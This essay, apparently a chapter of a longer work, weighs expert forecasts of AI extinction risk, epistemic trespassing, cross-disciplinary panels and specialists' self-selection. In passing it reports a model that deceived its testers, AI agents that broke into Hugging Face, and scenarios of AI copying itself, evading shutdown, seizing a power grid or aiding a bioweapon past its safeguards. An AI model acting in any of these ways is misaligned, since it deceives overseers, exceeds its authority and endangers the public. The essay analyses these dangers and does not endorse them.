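As Katja Grace argued in defense of her survey, governments cannot avoid guessing. A government that lets companies build more powerful AI is betting that the danger is small enough, whether or not it writes down a probability. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she recommends that people should often respond with urgent, more dedicated analysis of the problems that the survey's figures roughly indicate, rather than act on the exact figures.

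*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating the guess as a probability also lets people track who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for progress, and they support forecasting milestones such as AI's effects on the economy. But they disagree about extinction, where forecasters can't be held accountable in the same way.

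Wide disagreement also counts against people who are sure that AI is safe. If researchers' estimates run from almost nothing to near certainty, a politician cannot quote the low ones and say that the experts have dismissed the danger. Grace sees the disagreement as a reason to investigate the danger seriously. Véliz's word "clueless" has the same implication, because people who don't know how likely a disaster is should be cautious even though they can't confidently predict one.

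The most common mistake is to conclude that the probability is negligible because no one knows what it is. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. That may be right, but a government that dismisses the forecasts still has to assume something about the danger, and it can easily assume zero without noticing. Big Technology avoided this mistake. It called the risk "completely unquantifiable" but said it would be unwise to discount the fears completely.

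An estimate of the risk can depend heavily on an assumption that nobody can check. Suppose an official thinks the true risk is either 10% or 0.01%, with equal probability. Her average is about 5%, so her uncertainty leaves her with a high figure. If she instead gives the 10% estimate only one chance in a hundred of being right, the average falls to about 0.11%. She has no evidence to show which weights are right. Narayanan and Kapoor can take this as proof that the arithmetic is useless for policy, while their opponents can conclude from it that no one is justified in giving a tiny number.

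The exact probability may matter less than either side thinks. A reader commenting on Hanania's article argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy of trying to make the risk far smaller. This is persuasive for figures in that range, but it doesn't help if the dispute is between 1% and one in a million, because a 1% risk could justify drastic measures that would be foolish at one in a million.

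In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He did not consider himself an expert and was less worried than the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman. He joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and with so much at stake he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question.

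### Policies that do not need a number

Narayanan and Kapoor still think governments should act. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they recommend policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protections, duties to report accidents, more technical expertise in government and more research on the risks. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 and someone who thinks it will never arrive could both support these.

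Other policies reduce one risk but increase another. Limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the greater danger. Releasing models openly would spread power and help defenders, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend that governments cautiously promote competition and wide access for now, and be ready to change course.

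Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to restricting AI development does depend on a view about the future. They had written that restrictions were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their 2024 essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's former name, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can forecast the risk. The essay recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander thought such policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's best defense is that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has the burden of proof. But many people would set that political principle aside if the danger were large enough, and it doesn't show that the danger is small.

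*Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under deep uncertainty, warns that governments are tempted to wait for better evidence when they are uncertain, and that waiting has its own risks. LawAI, an institute for research on law and AI, likewise favors measures that keep a government's options open in a broad range of scenarios.

### Sincere but wrong

In October 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor responded in AI as Normal Technology to Coxon's warning. They thought most people had considered only two explanations, that the danger is real and imminent or that the warnings are some kind of hype. They proposed a third, that the warnings are "sincere but simply wrong and counterproductive to AI safety."

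Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, and they credit the effective altruists for saying so. In 2019 an international panel warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and it estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments did not prepare, and most of the recommendations that at least 11 panels and commissions had made since 2009 were never carried out. Pandemics have a long history from which to estimate their frequency, so even a well-founded number doesn't guarantee action. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider it possible that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, and they want security researchers to study it. They complain that Coxon's prediction of extinction drew vastly more attention than the agents' actual break-ins had.

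Their argument about probabilities does not justify the word "wrong". If nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, they can call Hubinger's 10% unfounded, but they cannot know that it is too high. They have other reasons to think it is. In the 2025 paper they argued that organizations will not let an AI make important decisions until it has proved reliable at lesser ones, and that deception is an engineering problem which better AI will also help to detect. Narayanan told Persuasion in July 2026 that it is valid to worry about existential threats and research them, but that AI's effects will take decades because there are so many obstacles to putting a capable model to use in the world. These arguments are serious, but they are also forecasts of how companies and governments will behave over many years, so they deserve the same caution as the specialists' forecasts.

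A legislator can accept the case against the numbers and still treat some opinions as better informed than others. She has little reason to care whether Hubinger says 10% or 5%, and no reason to use either figure in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were an accident rate. But if he tells her that a model deceived its testers, and under what conditions, he is drawing on the kind of practice that Kahneman and Klein thought could produce skill, and she should give that more weight than a stranger's opinion. The critics also prefer some estimates to others. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than more pessimistic forecasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if they had to rely on anyone's estimates, they would choose the forecasters' over the AI experts'. They based that preference on older research, and the tournament questions graded since then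 have not supported it.

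## The case for drawing on many disciplines

If the people who study AI risk are as uneven in their skills as the auditors Kahneman and Klein described, it may be better to ask several kinds of expert, each about the part of the risk claim they know from practice. Virologists know what it takes to grow a pathogen, and security researchers know how far an intruder can get inside a network. Economists study how competition affects a company that wants to slow down, political scientists study how governments react to warnings, psychologists study how readily people trust a machine, and sociologists of technology study who gains power when an invention spreads. Few of these scholars appear in news coverage of extinction risk.

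### Whom the news treats as an expert

Prospect's essay on Coxon's warning quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objecting to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle." According to the essay, journalists believe almost anything people in the AI industry tell them, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box." An exchange on *Newsnight* fits this account. When Hinton endorsed Hubinger's estimate, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, said only "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked him how the AI would do it, and then put his answer to a virologist.

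Bender wants "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the power that technology companies are gathering. This is a political reason for drawing on many disciplines, and it would hold even if a broader group estimated the risk no better than a narrow one.

The essay also gives examples of AI researchers talking about the mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and a prominent voice in AI safety, has said that people speaking are "just next-word predictors too," a claim that, according to the essay, would surprise linguists. Hinton suspects that today's AI is conscious, an opinion that very few cognitive scientists share. These remarks show how easily an audience can extend a scientist's authority to a subject he has not studied. Neither bears directly on catastrophe, since an AI would not have to be conscious to do great harm.

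Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and policy at University College London and is an author of the UCL survey, worries about how the extinction debate affects regulation. He argues that if governments write rules for "a future fantasy," they "lose sight of where the real power lies" and give up on governing the technology that already exists. Prospect lists harms that concern critics like him, including stolen intellectual property, data centers' energy use, lost jobs, and one industry's growing hold over public life.

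Stilgoe's argument is about priorities, and it gives no reason to think extinction unlikely. It would be a good reason to regulate present systems even if extinction were likely. It also assumes that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other, which may be true of newspapers but seems less true of people who work on AI risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts put the concentration of power among the five most severe risks, close to AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

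### What the people who predict extinction know

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who took part in the 2022 exchange about GPT-3, thinks most people inside the AI industry who predict extinction know very little about the fields through which they imagine it would come. A writer at Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, agrees and adds that these scenarios depend on many connections between data centers and the physical world that may not exist. The writer finds it easier to imagine a rogue AI taking over the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid and locking out the operators, a scenario whose plausibility a grid engineer could judge.

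In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) values Coxon's posts as testimony about what Coxon's colleagues think, but says that some of Coxon's claims fall outside his expertise, a distinction the media rarely make.

The same test applies to Marcus, who assures Cooper, a CNN host, that he needn't worry about extinction by 2030. That is a judgment about viruses, power grids and armies as well as AI. But doubt is easier to justify than confidence in a catastrophe, which requires being right about all four parts of the risk claim. Good grounds for thinking any one part very improbable are enough for doubt. Marcus disagrees with Coxon mainly about timing, and the pace of AI is the part of the claim closest to his own subject.

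Political scientists might have a similar complaint. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks people who warn of AI catastrophe expect politicians to respond sensibly to careful arguments and fail to account for bad faith, impulse and petty rivalry. Marcus's example is a dispute over military uses of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and for drones that act without human control. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, rebuffed him and got a contract with OpenAI instead. Mock also says the forecasts of those who warn of catastrophe have been wrong "nearly without exception." That is unfair to their technical forecasts, several of which came true, but he has a much better case on politics. Even Nardo's friendly review of the specialists' record found that their political predictions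 mostly failed.

### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne examined experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the claim and found no such effects. Pauling accused them of fraud, and vitamin makers paid for his campaign.

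Ballantyne says an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Trespassers lack one or both. He objects to people holding confident opinions about a subject outside their own, but not to their investigating it.

Trespassing is hard to avoid because many questions span more than one field. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. To find out what killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Nobody masters all four, so anyone who answers alone is trespassing somewhere. He suspects that most important questions are hybridized. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe certainly is, so AI specialists, virologists and economists would all be trespassing if they answered it alone.

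Ballantyne considers three excuses a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, which is reasonable to say of astrology but hard to know about a field one hasn't studied. The second is that evidence from one's own field already settles the matter, but then it is odd that informed people are still arguing. The third, which he expects to hear most often, is that skill in one field carries over to the next. This excuse matters most for AI risk, because many specialists come from a movement that prizes general skill in reasoning.

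Psychologists have tested how well skills transfer to new problems. In a 1941 experiment, boys in Cincinnati shot BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. So skills can transfer when the new problem has the same underlying structure as the old one. When the structure is different, people may apply their skills anyway. Experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, and one child who had answered 36 explained that this was what you do in such problems. Similarly, an AI researcher who is used to software, which anyone can copy perfectly in seconds, may expect a laboratory procedure to be as easy to copy.

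The superforecasters nearly tied with the experts in the 2022 tournament, which is some evidence against Ballantyne's pessimism. But the superforecasters had read the experts' reasoning, so they were doing what he recommends. He advises people who must trespass never to do it alone, and to try out their answers on a colleague from the other field.

Hinton said that AI will be able to "design nasty computers and biological viruses," according to NDTV. He is as well placed as anyone to judge whether AI systems will become good at design, but whether a designed virus would survive, spread and kill is a question for virologists. A virologist can also go beyond her expertise. If she says that no chatbot will ever replace years of laboratory training, she knows a great deal about the training but may know nothing about how much chatbots will improve.

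Both could stay within their competence by making conditional claims. Ballantyne treats a statement of the form "if another field shows this, then that follows" as part of the speaker's own field. Hinton, for example, could say what AI will probably be able to design without saying how many people the result would kill.

The idea has critics. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to decide who is a trespasser, and doubts that the biologist Richard Dawkins, another of Ballantyne's examples, trespassed by writing about religion. The question is hard to settle for AI risk, because no university department has an undisputed claim to the subject. Marcus and AI-risk specialists can accuse each other of trespassing. Trespassers are easier to identify on narrower questions, such as whether a certain kind of laboratory work is difficult.

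### One attack, step by step

An AI-assisted biological attack is among the most discussed potential causes of mass death. The relevant expertise changes quickly from one step of such an attack to the next.

| Question | Who can best judge it | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone try? | Terrorism researchers, intelligence analysts | The AI companies' records of misuse |
| Will the AI help, despite its safeguards? | Researchers who test and attack AI models | Biologists to check whether its answers are right |
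| Can the attackers produce a working pathogen? | Virologists, microbiologists | A forecast of what AI will be able to do by then |
| How far would it spread, and how many would die? | Epidemiologists, physicians | The properties of a pathogen that nobody has seen |
| Would governments contain it? | Public health officials, political scientists, economists | The speed and size of the outbreak |

AI companies hold evidence about the misuse of their models that no scholar has. NDTV reports that Anthropic and Google have disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons. But it takes someone who studies terrorism to judge how many of these attempts are serious.

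The help an AI gives is hard to separate from the ability of the person receiving it. A safety researcher can find out whether a model answers a dangerous question, but not whether a beginner could use the answer. A writer with a doctorate in neuroscience gave a small, harmless example in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The writer looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and could not make sense of the results. Claude could have explained the terms, but the writer thought that putting the knowledge to any use would still take an exhausting amount of effort. One person's experience is weak evidence, and better chatbots may reduce the effort. Still, it suggests that even training in a neighboring science can leave someone far from competent, which is a reason for caution among AI researchers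 with no training in biology.

Each group in the table could give a conditional probability for its own step. An epidemiologist, for example, could estimate the deaths if the attackers released a pathogen with certain properties. Multiplying the answers would give the probability of the whole sequence, as with the four parts of the risk claim. But somebody has to combine the answers and decide how the steps affect one another, since a model that helps attackers may also help doctors to develop a vaccine. No discipline trains people to do this, so a generalist may have to, preferably working with all the specialists. Even an attack that killed millions would fall far short of extinction, so an epidemiologist would also have to judge whether any outbreak could reach the remote populations that the superforecasters had in mind.

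### Panels that mix disciplines

Governments and universities have begun to form panels of people from different fields. The best-known result is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI and now warns about its dangers. More than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of an advisory panel, but Bengio and the writers had the final say over the text. The first edition, published in January 2025, had senior advisers including Hinton, Dietterich and Narayanan, who disagree about the risk of extinction, and the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson.

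The report describes disagreement in words instead of averaging it into a probability. The 2025 edition stated that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood but think its severity warrants attention. The 2026 edition concluded that current systems lack the capabilities for it but are improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months later, so that judgment may already need revision. Even without a percentage, a legislator learns that informed people hold each of the three positions on loss of control.

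In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposed the names after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Under the rules, the panel should have expertise in AI, a range of disciplines, and a balance of regions and of men and women. To keep any one group from dominating, no more than two members may come from the same country or institution. The panel summarizes existing research and does not prescribe policy. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it cannot examine some of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, such as its use in nuclear command.

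A third approach is to collect ratings instead of writing a joint text. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland did this in *Prioritization of Risks*, which draws on 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

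To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as a position at an AI laboratory or a university post focused on AI risk, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them took part. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, mentions risk managers from banks, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors and government policymakers. The academics' affiliations include departments of philosophy and economics, a center for human factors research and an animal welfare program.

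The participants came from 37 countries, but 79% of those whose region the study lists were from North America or Europe. Three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa.

The entry rules also limited the participants' range of knowledge. All but three of the 272 had worked on AI risk for at least two years. A virologist who had spent her career on influenza and never written about AI could not have joined, although she might be the best person to judge the third step of a biological attack. The study describes its participants as "AI risk specialists" and warns that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts. Many work on subjects such as discrimination or privacy, so they are a more varied group than the specialists on catastrophic risk. But they had all chosen to work on AI risk, and a mixture of disciplines does not remove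 that self-selection.

Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming nobody takes new precautions, raters on average put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. With practical, affordable precautions, the first two estimates fell to about 12%, and the estimate for AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes fell from about 17% to 9%.

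The experts agreed most about who should act, giving the developers of general-purpose AI and the governments that regulate them the main responsibility for nearly every risk. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable. The study counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. It did not apply this test to the severity of harm. Opinions on severity differed most about the chance of a catastrophe, especially for unprecedented risks. So the percentages, including the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, are averages of conflicting views.

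A reader also can't tell what the panel thought about the biological attack. The category of weapons and cyberattacks ranges from malware to autonomous weapons and engineered diseases, and a person could qualify to rate it by knowing about only one of them. According to the study, an AI that helps make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under dangerous capabilities as well. Because a loss of more than $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, some of the 21% may reflect cyberattacks that kill nobody.

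News reports tend to omit these details. NDTV reported that more than 270 experts had found a 10% chance that AI could cause catastrophic harm within five years. That can't be their estimate for AI as a whole, because they put one risk alone at 21.5%. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, and the study did not collect a combined estimate.

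### People who have not met the arguments

AI-risk specialists have a serious objection to consulting other fields. Someone from outside may bring knowledge that the panel lacks but, being new to the debate, may also repeat a mistake that the specialists answered years ago. In his reply to Pinker, Alexander writes, "I feel like we've had this discussion before." Pinker had written that the catastrophe scenarios treat superintelligence as perfect omniscience. Alexander answers that he needs no such premise. He assumes only that future models will be more intelligent than present ones, as GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that they will eventually be more intelligent than people.

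Alexander is right that his case doesn't require omniscience, and a panel of people who thought it did would waste a lot of time. But his minimal argument covers only the first part of the risk claim. A virologist can say where an AI's plan to use a virus would fail without having an opinion about the future of GPT. She only has to know what the specialists think an AI might do with a virus, which someone can explain to her in an afternoon. The objection is much stronger against outsiders who judge AI itself, as Pinker did.

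In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley say that relevant skills and evidence can justify trespassing by such outsiders more often than most philosophers have recognized, but only if the outsiders also know how and to whom to defer. By deference they mean taking a field's opinions and the shape of its debates very seriously, without necessarily accepting them. A panel can help its members do this, as in the MIT study, where each participant could read the others' reasons before revising a rating.

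The same standard applies to the specialists. If a biologist should learn why people fear superintelligence before dismissing it, a specialist who writes about engineered pandemics should find out why some virologists think such pandemics are so hard to create. Consulting one friendly biologist isn't enough. Ballantyne admits that trespassers may not be able to tell whether a collaborator's views represent the other field, and specialists who choose their own advisers could easily choose people who already agree with them. This is another reason to let somebody else pick most of the panel.

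A panel drawn from many disciplines may still not agree, just as months of discussion produced little agreement in the 2022 tournament. But it can at least report which step its members disagree about, and whether the people who know that step best are worried or doubtful.

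## Do people worry because they studied the risk, or study it because they worry?

Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon's account, said that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones. This may be because they have learned more about the danger. But they may also have joined early, when the promise to avoid a catastrophe was a larger part of the companies' appeal, or calmer colleagues may have left for other jobs. Only the first explanation gives an outsider a reason to worry too.

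The same doubt applies to AI-risk specialists outside the companies. Nearly all of them take the danger seriously, surely partly because of what they found when they studied it and partly because people who already take it seriously choose to study it. How much weight their opinion deserves depends heavily on how much each reason contributes.

### A field that fills with worried people

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 AI researchers, 1,000 are worried about a catastrophe and 9,000 are not. Worried people are much more likely to make the risk their career. If 20% of them join the new field, compared with 0.5% of the rest, the field will have 200 worried members and 45 unworried ones, so 82% of its members will be worried.

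This calculation doesn't depend on whether the risk is real. As long as nobody changes their mind after joining, an outsider would find 82% of the specialists worried even if AI were harmless. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A specialist picked at random has a 0.82 chance of being worried in either case, so the ratio is 0.82 / 0.82 = 1, and the specialist's worry is not evidence for or against the risk.

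Now suppose that studying the risk corrects 30% of the members who are wrong. If the risk is real, the 45 unworried members are wrong, and 13 or 14 of them become worried, which raises the worried share to 87%. If the risk is not real, 60 of the 200 worried members stop worrying, and the share falls to 57%. The likelihood ratio is now 0.87 / 0.57, or about 1.5. An outsider who thought the risk had a 10% chance of being real should raise that to about 14% after meeting one worried specialist.

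However, people who decide that a danger is imaginary seldom keep working on it. If the 60 who examined the danger and rejected it move to other work, nobody counts them. Of the remaining 185 members, 140 are worried, which raises the worried share from 57% to 76%. The ratio drops to about 1.15, so the outsider should raise their estimate only from 10% to 11%.

In practice the outsider doesn't know how many people of each kind joined, which makes things worse. If only 0.23% of the unworried researchers had joined, and the members who calmed down had left, a field devoted to an imaginary risk would also be 87% worried. So the share of worried specialists means little by itself. It is much more useful to know how many members changed their minds after joining, and in which direction. In the example, nobody stops worrying if the risk is real, and 60 people do if it isn't. (This assumes that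 evidence changed their minds. People may also come to agree with their colleagues in order to fit in.)

### How an argument loses its skeptics

This filtering can begin long before anyone takes a job. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* quotes the economist Philip Trammell on what happens when an enthusiast presents an unusual claim in stages. People who find the first stage weak stop listening, and only the others hear the second. After a few stages, most of those who have heard the whole case believe it.

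Suppose 1,000 people start on a five-step argument, and at each step a fifth of those still listening disagree and leave. About 328 will accept all five steps. These believers can truthfully say that everyone who studied the full argument accepts it. They can also tell any skeptic that four-fifths of the people who considered the step the skeptic rejects had no objection to it. Both statements would be true whether the argument was good or bad. Trammell thinks that if people chosen at random had to hear the whole argument, most would not be persuaded.

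Specialists often complain, often rightly, that their critics have not engaged with the arguments. But many critics stopped reading because the opening did not convince them, so the fact that they stopped is poor evidence that reading further would have changed their minds.

### What came first among philosophers of religion

Philosophy offers the best-documented parallel. Philosophers of religion have studied the arguments about God's existence more closely than other philosophers have, and most of them reach the opposite conclusion. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* reports that about 67% of all respondents accepted or leaned toward atheism, but 69.5% of the philosophers of religion accepted or leaned toward theism.

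An earlier round in 2009 found much the same. Skeptic Ink (2013) reported that 21% of the specialists were atheists, compared with 87% of other philosophers. (These figures seem to leave out people who chose neither side, since only 73% of all respondents were atheists.) The writer thought that either studying religion reveals good reasons to believe in God or believers choose to study it, and strongly suspected the second.

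In an anonymous survey reported in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, Helen De Cruz (2018) asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field and whether their beliefs had changed since they became philosophers. Some gave reasons that presupposed faith, such as wanting to understand what they already believed. Seventeen people, or 12.2%, had gone from religious belief to unbelief, often as undergraduates who had just encountered the philosophical objections. Thirteen, or 9.4%, had gone from atheism or agnosticism to belief. These changes left four fewer believers in a group of about 139, so most of the theists had believed before they began studying philosophy.

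Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, pointed out that there were more believers to begin with, so more people could lose their faith than gain one. These counts therefore don't show that philosophy weakens faith. He counted 85 theists, of whom 17 (20%) stopped believing. Of the 54 others, 13 (24%) started. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. About a fifth of the philosophers changed sides, but studying philosophy did not clearly make them more or less likely to believe.

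De Cruz's results have two weaknesses that would also affect a survey of AI-risk specialists. She expects that philosophers underreported the influence of upbringing and emotion, because they like to think that arguments guide them. She also surveyed only people who worked in philosophy of religion at the time. Someone who lost their faith and moved to logic would not have qualified, so the true rate at which believers lose their faith could be well above 20%. A survey of the imaginary field would likewise miss the 60 people who left it.

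Specialists' knowledge still has value even if their beliefs drew them to the field. De Cruz also asked philosophers to rate arguments about God, and at first she thought they mainly favored their own side. According to First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012), analyzing the individual arguments more closely convinced her that specializing also made a difference. Specialists may therefore be good judges of which arguments are strong, even if the number of them who believe the conclusion is little evidence for it. Specialists also criticize their own field. Draper and Nichols, who both work in philosophy of religion, call it too partisan, too polemical and too narrow in *Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion* (2013).

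Philosophers disagree about what people should do when they learn that an accident of biography shaped one of their beliefs. G. A. Cohen noticed that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that most Harvard students rejected. Nobody thinks the choice of university bears on who was right. Roger White compares such cases to learning that a belief came from a pill that produces beliefs at random, which would be a good reason to give it up. Others reply that reasonable people can sometimes draw different conclusions from the same evidence. De Cruz leans toward this view, but she found that irrelevant influences do affect philosophers of religion, and she tentatively concludes that this should concern them.

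White's pill is a harsh comparison for a specialist who, like Coxon, spent formative years among rationalists, because that movement gave its members arguments as well as a mood, and anyone can examine the arguments. The parallel with religion is also weakest here, since parents raise children as Christians or Muslims, but very few people learn to fear AI at home. Most of those who were worried when they joined the field had probably read a book like *Superintelligence* first, so their worry came before their career but after some study. But they chose what to read, so Trammell's filter applies to them too.

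### Do the unworried know the arguments?

If studying the risk makes people worry, researchers who know the arguments should be more worried than those who don't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that looked for this pattern. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about ten were safety researchers, most of whom he reached through an AI safety fellowship program.

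Field asked how well they knew several ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give an AI a reason to seek power and preserve itself, since it can achieve very little after someone switches it off. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, which makes researchers seem more ignorant than their answers show.)

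The least concerned respondents also tended to know the least about AI safety research. Scalable oversight, for example, means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew the idea at least fairly well, 15% thought that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

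Familiarity with AI safety concepts is linked to worry about catastrophic risks, but only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Most respondents (77%) thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and familiarity had almost no correlation with this view. The ten or so safety researchers knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they may account for much of the pattern.

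The pattern fits self-selection equally well, because a worried researcher will read safety papers and pick up their vocabulary. A person can also understand an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, though most of them did not know the term.

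One part of Field's survey could separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned each respondent to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. None of them clearly changed people's opinions. This is only weak evidence against the idea that unworried researchers just need to hear the case for worrying, because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes.

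In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, respondents who had discussed the impacts of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most gave the same 5% median as the whole sample. So researchers can give an estimate that most people would find alarming without joining the specialists' community or studying its arguments at length.

That result does little to explain why specialists give higher figures, such as the median of 30% in Bensinger's survey. Studying the risk may have raised their estimates from about 5%, or the field may have attracted people whose estimates were already high. The 5% may itself reflect little thought, since people who can't remember ever thinking about a question may just write down a small round number.

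### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its 2022 tournament by paying 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it to spend eight weeks finding out why they disagreed. This was much closer to study than five minutes of reading. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

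The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for explaining their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organizers started from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project.

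The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarize the other's view. The project resembled the test Trammell imagined because it kept skeptics listening to arguments when they might otherwise have stopped.

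Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which people survive under AI rule would not count. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even these small changes had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited the reaction of governments and the public to new AI systems such as GPT-4. Only one mentioned learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

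Rosenberg and colleagues found that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Different expectations for the next few years did not explain much either. One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would discover by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap.

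The two groups were closer about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human intellectual performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the skeptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450, so much of their dispute about this century is about how quickly change will come.

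The two groups started from different assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. As Vox explained, both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is more extraordinary: that AI will kill everyone, or that people will survive alongside something smarter than they are. Both groups also said they would treat a change of mind among their own peers as strong evidence.

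The experiment is the best evidence against the idea that skeptics are calm because nobody has explained the danger to them properly. Whichever side was wrong, eight weeks of study corrected almost none of its members. If years of study work no better, the majority view among specialists mostly reflects who chose to enter the field.

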